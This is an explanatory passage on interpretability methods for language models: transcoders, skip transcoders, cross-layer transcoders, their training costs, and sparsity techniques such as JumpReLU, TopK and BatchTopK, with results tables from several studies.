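Since encoder vectors are fixed, we can learn something about a feature without running the model on any text. The dot product of a token's embedding (the vector that starts its residual stream) with a feature's encoder vector measures how strongly that token would directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these scores for the whole vocabulary the feature's *de-embedding*.

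The highest-scoring tokens for one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. The list is a little broader than that label, since "-oglu" is a common ending of Turkish surnames and "-chenko" of Ukrainian ones.

De-embeddings work best in the first layer, where the token's own embedding makes up much of the input. In later layers, more of the input comes from other features and from attention heads. For a feature in one of these layers, we can de-embed the first-layer features that have the largest dot products with it.

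To find out how far this goes, Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine "blind" case studies, in which they tried to work out what a randomly chosen feature does without seeing any text that activates it. One was a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. They knew the position of a token on which it fired strongly, but not the token itself. Tracing the contributions on this hidden prompt led to these findings:

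- At the token itself, the important first-layer features had semicolons at the top of their de-embeddings.
- One token earlier, a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 contributed.
- Two tokens earlier, the contribution came from a feature whose strongest connections were to first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames.
- Six tokens earlier, there was a feature for an opening bracket.

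Without seeing the text, Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations. When they then looked at the prompt, it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and other examples that strongly activated the feature had the same form. This is an impressive result, although they used activations on the hidden prompt, as well as the weights, to choose which of many thousands of connections to follow. They acknowledge that a few case studies are weaker evidence than a systematic test would be.

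Two features can look connected in the weights even if the connection never matters. If 24,576 decoder vectors of length 1 pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, their dot products with any given encoder vector of length 1 would typically be around 0.04 in size, and the largest would be about 0.15 by chance. A moderately large dot product can therefore result from packing many directions into a small space. The two features may also never be active on the same text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) still lists as an open problem whether per-layer transcoders can reveal circuits from weights alone.

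### Skip transcoders

Sparsity makes it hard for a transcoder to imitate even a very simple operation in an MLP layer. Suppose that part of what a layer does is multiply its input by 0.1. If the input has 768 dimensions, the result can vary in 768 independent directions. A transcoder with 32 active features can write in only 32 directions at a time, so it would reproduce most of the result badly, even though a single matrix could compute it exactly.

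Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added such a matrix. Their *skip transcoder* computes

$$f(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. It replaces the L1 penalty. The path $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ goes straight from input to output without passing through any feature. For a transcoder with 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, it adds only about 1% to the number of weights. Both $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero, so at the beginning of training the network outputs the average MLP output for every input.

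The table below shows how much of the variance in the MLP's output Paulo and colleagues could explain in six layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model.

| Layer | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| 4 | 75.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 81.0% | 77.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 87.8% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 84.4% | 88.8% |

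From layer 2 onwards, the plain transcoder is slightly worse than the SAE, a less favourable result than in the 2024 comparison. Adding the skip path more than makes up for this, as it explains between a quarter and a half of the variance that the plain transcoder left unexplained in those layers. With 32 active features, inserting a plain transcoder into the model raised the next-token loss by 1.23%, and a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. With 64, the increases were 1.46% and 0.59%. A transcoder shouldn't get worse when it can use more features, so the 1.46% probably reflects a poor training run, and the gap of 0.5 percentage points at 32 features is the more reliable estimate. Scores for how easily a language model could explain the features were at least as good with the skip path as without it.

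Paulo and colleagues also tested models of up to about 2 billion parameters, but on those models they compared skip transcoders only with SAEs, which doesn't isolate the effect of the skip path. Gemma Scope 2 provides better evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) released this collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. It covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters and includes transcoders with and without the skip path. McDougall and colleagues report lower reconstruction error with the skip path. They also mapped how active features affected one another on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", and found that with the skip path, fewer features accounted for a given share of the total influence on the output.

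A skip transcoder can make the map smaller without making it a better explanation, because the skip path also carries effects between features. If one skip transcoder sits in a layer between the two features from the earlier example, feature $i$ also reaches feature $j$ through $W_{\text{skip}}$, which adds $e_j\cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i$ to their dot product of 0.4. If that term is 0.2, the total connection is 0.6, and an activation of 3 contributes 1.8. The connection still depends only on the weights, apart from normalisation, so tracing works as before. But a third of it now comes from a matrix with about 590,000 entries and no features that a person could label. Some features may be missing from the map only because this matrix carries the effects they would have carried.

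Paulo and colleagues left a closer analysis of the skip path to future work. They suggested comparing it with the best linear approximation of the MLP, which would help show how much of the layer's work is linear. McDougall and colleagues see a good reason to handle that linear work with the skip path instead of with features. A single concept can be spread over several layers, and where an MLP layer only rotates the concept's representation, a linear map describes this more faithfully than a new feature in every layer would.

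## Letting one feature write to many layers

Like skip paths, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) handle concepts that persist across several layers. Each CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, from its own layer to the last.

Letting one feature write to many layers is meant to reduce the duplication that per-layer transcoders can produce. Each of these transcoders has to reproduce its own MLP layer independently. If several layers in a row add information about the same city, each transcoder needs its own feature for that city, and a map of the computation shows a row of near-copies.

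### A chain of Copenhagen features

Ameisen and colleagues found a clear example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an analogy whose answer is Denmark. With per-layer transcoders, the map contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a CLT, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path. On a capital-city analogy like this one, the average path length from the prompt to the output was 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT, when both had 10 million features in total.

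Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break. A CLT needs only one feature to carry the Copenhagen information, while seven per-layer transcoders need one each. If each of the seven has a 90% chance of containing a usable feature, all of them will have one only about 48% of the time, and a single missing feature would stop a researcher from tracing the path back to the prompt.

McDougall and colleagues found the same repetition when they built multi-layer dictionaries for Gemma Scope 2. They first tried starting from features in their single-layer dictionaries, but this picked features in different layers that represented "more or less the same concept". They then went through the layers in order. Whenever they chose a feature, they excluded the later-layer features whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector. This allowed a wider range of concepts.

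Collapsing a chain can also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer map showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the CLT map left out.

### The equations

At each layer $\ell$, the CLT computes its feature activations from the residual stream vector $x^\ell$:

$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. So far this is the same as a per-layer transcoder. The difference is in how the CLT predicts the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$:

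$$\hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the decoder vectors that features in layer $\ell'$ use to write to layer $\ell$. The prediction for layer 1 uses only layer 1 features, while the prediction for layer 10 sums contributions from features in layers 1 to 10.

For example, suppose that on the token "Copenhagen" the MLP in layer 1 outputs (2, 0) and the MLP in layer 2 outputs (0, 1). A CLT can reproduce both outputs with one feature in layer 1. If the feature's activation is 2, its decoder vectors can be (1, 0) for layer 1 and (0, 0.5) for layer 2. Because the decoder vectors can point in different directions, one feature can stand for the same concept even if the underlying model represents that concept differently in each layer.

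The reconstruction loss adds up the squared errors of all $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert \hat y^\ell-y^\ell\rVert^2$$

Researchers can train per-layer transcoders one at a time, but they have to train all layers of a CLT together, because changing a feature in layer 1 changes the error in every later layer, and the features there must adjust. During training, the vectors $x^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ come from the underlying model, so an error in one layer's prediction doesn't affect the inputs to the next layer's features.

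The sparsity penalty also covers all layers:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert D_i^\ell\rVert\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose, and the function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The vector $D_i^\ell$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. In the example, joining (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) gives (1, 0, 0, 0.5), which has a length, or norm, of about 1.12.

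Without the decoder norm in the sparsity penalty, training could reduce the penalty by halving a feature's activations and doubling its decoder vectors, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and makes nothing sparser. Multiplying the activations by the norm keeps the penalty the same under this rescaling.

The joined norm also explains why training tends to produce one feature rather than a chain of copies. The single Copenhagen feature has an activation of 2 and a norm of 1.12, which gives a product of 2.24. Two separate features, one per layer, would have products of 2 and 1. If $c$ is small, tanh is nearly a straight line and the penalties are in the ratio of 2.24 to 3. If $c$ is large, every active feature adds about 1 to the penalty, so the ratio is 1 to 2. The single feature has the lower penalty in both cases, whether the underlying model detects Copenhagen once or detects it again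 in layer 2.

The dot-product formula for transcoders needs only a small change. A feature in layer 1 directly affects a feature in layer 4 through everything it has written to the residual stream in layers 1, 2 and 3. We therefore add up its decoder vectors for those three layers before taking the dot product with the later feature's encoder vector.

### Counting the weights

All these decoder vectors make CLTs very large. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, researchers at ByteDance trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about 8 billion weights, 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The CLT has 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total.

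A matrix between the residual stream and one layer's features has 4,096 × 32,768 entries, or about 134 million. The encoders need 36 such matrices, one per layer. For the decoders, each layer's features need a separate matrix for every layer they write to. Features in layer 1 write to 36 layers, those in layer 2 write to 35, and so on down to 1, which makes 666 matrices.

| | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
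|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | 4.8 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Decoder weights | 4.8 billion | 89.4 billion |
| Total | 9.7 billion | 94.2 billion |

The CLT has more than ten times as many weights as the model it is meant to explain. The number of decoder matrices grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so a model with 72 layers and the same width would need about four times as many.

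Training takes even more memory than the weights themselves, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found, in a joint report by researchers from five organisations called *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), that 16-bit numbers were precise enough for the weights but that training generally became unstable unless the averages used 32 bits. At those precisions, a CLT of ByteDance's size needs about 190 GB for its weights and 750 GB for the averages, which would fill twelve 80 GB GPUs before any activations or gradients. Lindsey and colleagues had some success with dropping one of the two averages, called momentum, which halves the memory needed for the averages. McDougall and colleagues also trained without momentum.

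### Anthropic's training runs

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. Its reconstruction error, averaged over layers and scaled to the size of the target, was about 11.5%, and its L0 was 88. The model's first layer has no MLP, so this averages about five active features in each of the remaining 17 layers.

Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. It had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. It left almost twice as large a share of the MLP outputs unexplained as the 18-layer model's CLT did, even though it had three times as many features and more than twice as many were active on each token. As the CLTs got larger, the error fell on both models. L0 also fell on Haiku but stayed about the same on the 18-layer model.

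Ameisen and colleagues didn't publish how much compute these runs used, but they estimated how much similar CLTs would need for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models.

| Underlying model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the smaller run would take about a day and the larger one about 20 days. The larger run needs 18 times as many operations. A factor of three comes from the extra tokens, and a factor of six comes from having 2.5 times as many features, each with more and longer decoder vectors.

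Reducing the error by adding features requires a much larger CLT. ByteDance's researchers varied the number of features per layer from 8,192 to 32,768 while keeping the number of active features fixed, and found that each doubling lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. For Qwen3-8B-Base, such a CLT would have about 7 trillion weights.

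### Are CLTs worth the cost?

With the same number of features, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) beat per-layer transcoders on every measure that Ameisen and colleagues tried, including reconstruction error and automated scores of how interpretable the features were. But the CLT in this comparison has many more weights, and the same training budget could instead be used to train much larger per-layer transcoders.

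Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. CLTs need far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature takes. The researchers add that per-layer transcoders can still produce interesting results and may suit groups that find them easier to build.

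Lindsey and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a 12-layer model. They gave the per-layer transcoders 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768, for totals of about 2.4 and 2.3 billion weights. At the same level of sparsity, the CLTs generally let researchers trace more of the model's output back to the prompt through features, though per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model from Meta. These results support Ameisen and colleagues' claim, but the GPT-2 runs used only 100 million training tokens, and four of the joint report's authors had also worked on the original CLT paper.

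It isn't clear why the extra decoder vectors help, and Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open question. One hypothesis is that MLP layers partly act as linear maps that carry a concept forward from layer to layer, and the extra decoder vectors capture this. If so, skip transcoders should offer much of the same benefit with much less compute. In the GPT-2 tests, skip paths lowered the reconstruction error but didn't make more of the output traceable. On Llama 3.2 1B, they gave some advantage, though less than CLTs did.

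They also tried to save weights by sharing decoders. In their *incremental* CLT, each layer has a single decoder matrix that features from all earlier layers also use, so it has only as many weights as a per-layer transcoder with the same number of features. With the total number of weights matched, the incremental CLT did about as well as per-layer transcoders, and adding a skip path raised its performance to that of ordinary CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest another form of sharing, in which all features use the same linear map from one layer to the next.

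### Network traffic

A large CLT doesn't fit on one GPU, so researchers have to split it across several. Ameisen and colleagues give each GPU a share of the features, with all the encoder and decoder vectors for those features. For each batch of tokens, every GPU calculates what its features contribute to the predicted MLP outputs. The GPUs then sum these contributions over the network to get the full prediction, which each GPU uses to update its own weights.

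The last exchange is much larger for a CLT. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a GPU that holds part of a per-layer transcoder contributes to one MLP output, or 4,096 numbers per token, while a GPU that holds part of a CLT contributes to all 36, or about 147,000. If both GPUs hold the same number of weights, they do the same amount of arithmetic, but the one holding part of the CLT sends 36 times as much data. This is a particular problem when the CLT doesn't fit on a single machine, which usually has eight GPUs, because connections between machines are slower than those within them.

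Only 360 of the 1.2 million features in ByteDance's CLT are active on each token, so the GPUs can send each other a list of the active features and their activations instead of full predictions. Each GPU stores a slice of every decoder vector, so it can use the list to calculate its own slice of all 36 outputs without adding up full predictions across the network. ByteDance's implementation sends four numbers for each active feature, or 1,440 per token.

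### Sparse decoding

An ordinary matrix multiplication also wastes computation on the decoder vectors of features whose activation is zero, which are the vast majority. Sparse decoding looks up and adds only the decoder vectors of the active features. CLTs gain more from this than per-layer transcoders do because so many of their weights are in the decoders.

ByteDance's researchers measured the effect on 128 GPUs with 8,192 tokens per training step.

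| Method | Computation | Communication | Total time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features split across GPUs, all decoder vectors used | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.025 s | 1.0× |
| Active features exchanged, all decoder vectors used | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 0.552 s | 1.9× |
| Active features exchanged, only their decoder vectors used | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 0.355 s | 2.9× |

About 70% of the time saved comes from the change in the second row, before the GPUs skip any decoder vectors. Communication took up only 22% of the original step, so the network wasn't the main limit in this setup. At these speeds, the full run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 1.6 days instead of 4.6, not counting the time to run Qwen3.

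By the formulas in the ByteDance paper, sparse decoding removes about 98% of the operations in a training step, but computation time fell by only 65%. One likely reason is that GPU memory speed limits how fast scattered decoder vectors can be looked up, whereas an ordinary matrix multiplication can read a decoder vector once and use it for many tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that the time spent reading memory almost fully explained the speed of the best sparse decoding programs they tested.

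Sparse decoding is simplest when the number of active features (L0) is fixed, as it is in ByteDance's CLT. With JumpReLU, L0 varies, and early in training it can be so high that ordinary multiplication is faster. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that monitors L0 and switches to sparse decoding once it is low enough. In the paper's run on Llama 3.2 1B, L0 had dropped below 100 by a third of the way through training.

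### Storing the activations

Training also requires the input and output of every MLP layer for hundreds of millions of tokens. For 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B, these inputs and outputs take about 20 TB of storage. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 TB by rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing the files. The rounding introduces an error of 12.5%, which is as large as the reconstruction error of Anthropic's best CLT for the 18-layer model. Draye and colleagues don't report how much the rounding error affects the trained features.

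One reason to store activations is to shuffle them, so that each batch contains tokens from many different texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained without shuffling were significantly worse. Lindsey and colleagues found that training without shuffling was less stable but had little effect on the final result. They suggest that shuffling may matter less with large batches. ByteDance's researchers avoided the storage problem by keeping a buffer of about 164,000 tokens in memory. They drew random batches from the buffer and refilled it with up to 512 tokens from each new text.

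### Open CLTs and tools

Anthropic hasn't released its CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers have had to train their own on open models. Goodfire trained CLTs on GPT-2 to study how it completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. According to Lindsey and colleagues, one feature fired only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers. Another promoted even numbers after an odd starting year, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire concluded that CLTs can reveal interesting structure with limited human guidance, but that they may break down a computation differently from other methods.

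In 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Circuit-Tracer*, introduced an open-source library for finding, displaying and testing connections between features. Hanna and Piotrowski developed it as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It works with both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. The documentation on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists CLTs for three models:

- Gemma 2 2B, with either 426,000 or 2.5 million features
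- Llama 3.2 1B, with 524,000 features
- GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI

People can also browse the features of a Gemma 2 2B CLT on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything.

Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs with about 256,000 or 512,000 features, but McDougall and colleagues released them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models (270 million and 1 billion weights). For the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, they released per-layer transcoders and some dictionaries that cover four selected layers. They used sparse decoding for the multi-layer dictionaries, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers.

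CLT-Forge makes it feasible for a university laboratory to train a CLT. Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Training took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s, or 136 GPU hours. The CLT has about 20 billion weights, compared with just over 1 billion in the model. Across their runs on GPT-2 and Llama, CLTs explained about 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source code to train a CLT on a model of this size, although Lindsey and colleagues had reported results from CLTs on the same model in 2025.

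ByteDance has also released the weights of its CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. Its researchers say that the cost of training kept them from going larger.

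## How sparsity is enforced during training

Anthropic's CLTs keep most features at zero by using JumpReLU with a sparsity penalty, while ByteDance's CLT allows exactly 360 active features per token. The first SAEs and transcoders used an L1 penalty instead, which distorts the activations of active features.

### L1 penalties shrink activations

Suppose that a single feature is active, that its decoder vector has length 1, and that an activation of $t$ would reproduce the target exactly. With an L1 penalty, training looks for the activation $a$ that minimises

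$$(a-t)^2+\lambda a$$

Suppose the loss for a feature with activation $a \ge 0$ is $(a-t)^2+\lambda a$, where $t$ is the activation that minimizes reconstruction error and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. The derivative, $2(a-t)+\lambda$, is zero at $a=t-\lambda/2$. With $t=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the best activation is 0.8. With the same $\lambda$, if $t$ is below 0.2, the best activation is zero and the feature is off.

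The penalty is meant to switch off weak features, but it also subtracts 0.2 from every feature that stays on. This side effect is called shrinkage, and it proportionally affects weak features the most. A feature with $t=0.3$ reads 0.1, a third of its proper value. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the shrinkage, but then more weak features stay on and L0 rises.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs with an L1 penalty produced reconstructions that were too small, and that a stronger penalty made them smaller still. They measured this shrinkage by calculating the rescaling factor that would minimise the reconstruction error.

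Shrinkage can be corrected after training by scaling the activations back up. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1-trained SAE and learned a new scale and constant for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between that SAE and the new kind they were proposing. The L1 penalty had apparently also led to worse directions, which rescaling can't fix.

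### Gated encoders

An SAE's encoder has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong each one is. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore split the encoder into two parts and multiplied their outputs:

$$f(x)=\mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate}}>0\big]\odot\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

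The encoder of a gated sparse autoencoder has two parts. The first, the gate, is 1 for features that are on and 0 for the rest. The second gives each feature's strength. To reduce the number of weights, both parts use the same encoder directions and differ only in a scale and a constant for each feature.

The gate is hard to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the L1 penalty to the gate's value before thresholding, whenever that value is positive. They also added a third loss term, which trains these positive values to reconstruct the target on their own through a frozen copy of the decoder. The copy is frozen so that these values, which the L1 penalty shrinks, don't affect the real decoder.

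Training a gated SAE runs the decoder twice, which adds 50% to the computation in each step, so gated SAEs were compared with L1 SAEs that had 50% more features. On models of up to 7 billion weights, gated SAEs often needed half as many active features to preserve the model's next-token loss equally well. Human raters judged 342 features without knowing which type of SAE they came from and slightly preferred the gated ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

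### JumpReLU and its learned threshold

A gated encoder with shared directions is mathematically the same as an ordinary encoder followed by JumpReLU, with a separate threshold for each feature. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trained the thresholds directly and dropped the separate gate and the third loss term.

A threshold helps because concept directions overlap, so the encoder often computes a small positive value for a concept that is absent. Suppose the encoder computes 0.3 when a concept is absent and 1 when it is present. An encoder with a plain ReLU can remove the 0.3 by subtracting 0.3 from both values, but this also reduces the 1 to 0.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 sets the 0.3 to 0 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

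The penalty can now be $\lambda$ times the number of active features. In the single-feature example, keeping the feature on adds $\lambda$ to the loss and switching it off adds $t^2$, so it should stay on when $t^2>\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.04$ the cut-off is 0.2, the same as for the L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.4$, but this penalty doesn't shrink activations above it.

| Exact activation $t$ | With the L1 penalty | With a penalty on the count |
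|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Counting brings back the problem of the missing gradient. If a feature's value on some token is 0.8, moving its threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing there. Over many tokens, however, a few values will lie between 0.50 and 0.51, and on those tokens the feature switches off. The average loss therefore does have a gradient, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived:

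$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta}=\big(\mathbb{E}[I\mid\pi=\theta]-\lambda\big)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold, $\pi$ is the feature's value before the threshold, and $p(\theta)$ measures how often that value is at the threshold. The term with $I$ is the average error that switching the feature off would add at that point. Training raises the threshold if this error is smaller than $\lambda$ and lowers it if the error is larger.

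They estimated this gradient from a batch of tokens with a *straight-through estimator*, which substitutes an artificial gradient for the missing one in a narrow window around the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.50 and the window runs from 0.49 to 0.51, a token with a value of 0.505 affects the threshold, but one with a value of 0.8 doesn't. A very narrow window makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside it, while a wide window makes it biased.

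On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 features raised the model's next-token loss no more than gated or TopK SAEs with the same L0, and often slightly less. Five human raters found features from all three about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs produced more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

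### Anthropic's tanh penalty

The tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used for their CLTs replaces the exact count with an approximation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a recipe that pairs this penalty with JumpReLU and sets its constant $c$ to 4. With a decoder vector of length 1, a feature with activation $a$ then contributes $\tanh(4a)$:

| Activation | Contribution to the penalty | Slope |
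|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.000 | almost 0 |

In Anthropic's sparsity penalty, every activation above about 0.5 adds roughly 1, so the total is close to the number of active features. Unlike the exact count, this total has a gradient that pushes weak activations towards zero. The penalty trains the encoder and decoder weights as well as the thresholds, whereas the penalty in *Jumping Ahead* trains only the thresholds.

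The tanh penalty saturates, or levels off, which prevents most of the shrinkage because lowering a strong activation a little barely reduces the penalty. Saturation also discourages duplicate features, since splitting an activation of 1 between two identical features raises the tanh penalty from 1.00 to 1.93 but leaves an L1 penalty at 1.

The drawback is that the penalty also does almost nothing to reduce a strong activation on tokens where the feature is of little use. If the activation there is 2, only the reconstruction loss can bring it down. Anthropic describes the recipe as a useful starting point and says it hasn't tested every choice extensively.

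### Penalties with a target

With any of these penalties, researchers choose $\lambda$ and find out at the end of training what L0 they got. If it is wrong, they have to train again, which is expensive for a CLT. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested a quadratic penalty with a target $T$ for the number of active features:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{T}-1\right)^2$$

ByteDance's researchers trained a JumpReLU CLT with a version of this penalty that differs only by a constant factor. Their target L0 was 360, but L0 settled at 452 because the penalty has less effect as L0 approaches the target. At 720 active features, L0 exceeds the target by 100%. At 396 the excess is 10%, so the pressure to reduce L0 is a tenth as strong, and at 360 there is none. One more active feature nearly always reduces the reconstruction error a little, so training settles above the target, where the two effects balance.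 A larger $\lambda$ would move this point closer to 360, but the researchers found that many features died when L0 fell too quickly.

As written, the formula also penalises tokens with fewer than $T$ active features. This works against one of JumpReLU's advantages, which is that simple tokens can use fewer features than complicated ones.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK, which Paulo and colleagues used in their skip transcoders, keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs this way at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their main loss was the squared error alone, so no penalty shrank the remaining activations. At the same L0, TopK SAEs had a lower error than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the gap grew with the number of features. Their largest SAE had 16 million features and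 was trained on activations from one layer of GPT-4.

TopK keeps the same number of features for every token, regardless of how many each token needs. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead fix the total number of features for a whole batch of tokens. Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k$ is 2. The first token has activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.8 on the first token and 0.6 and 0.2 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest activations in the batch, which are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the first token and 0.6 on the second.

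In the BatchTopK SAEs, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, however, it preserved the model's next-token loss better than JumpReLU only at the lowest L0 tested, 16.

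With BatchTopK, a feature's activation on one text can depend on the other texts in the batch. This makes it unsuitable for studying a single prompt, so after training Bussmann and colleagues switch to JumpReLU with one fixed threshold for all features. They set the threshold by taking the smallest activation kept in each of multiple batches and averaging these values.

### One budget for all layers

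In a CLT, features also compete across layers. The simplest extension of TopK, Per-Layer TopK, divides the budget of active features equally among the layers. With a budget of 360 features per token, each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base gets 10.

ByteDance researchers proposed Cross-Layer TopK, which pools the features of all layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores on each token. A feature's score is its activation times the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, the same product used in Anthropic's tanh penalty. For example, suppose two features in one layer score 0.3 and 0.2, and two in another score 0.9 and 0.8. A budget of one feature per layer keeps those scoring 0.3 and 0.9, while a shared budget of two keeps those scoring 0.9 and 0.8.

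| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | Nothing exactly | The number of active features per token and per layer |
| Per-Layer TopK | The number per token in each layer | Only which features are active |
| BatchTopK across layers | The total for each training batch | The number per token and per layer |
| Cross-Layer TopK | The total per token | The number per layer |

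### The comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base

In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* compared these four methods using CLTs of the same size. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and two scores for the graphs that researchers draw from a CLT. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of each feature's or output's direct input that comes from features and tokens instead of reconstruction errors.

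| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, quadratic penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – | – |
| BatchTopK, at inference | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

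Per-Layer and Cross-Layer TopK give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they choose the active features. Sharing the budget across layers lowers the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by just 0.57 percentage points, but it raises the replacement score by 0.04. The graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts for every method. The ByteDance researchers who report these results designed the best-scoring method, and they give single values without error bars.

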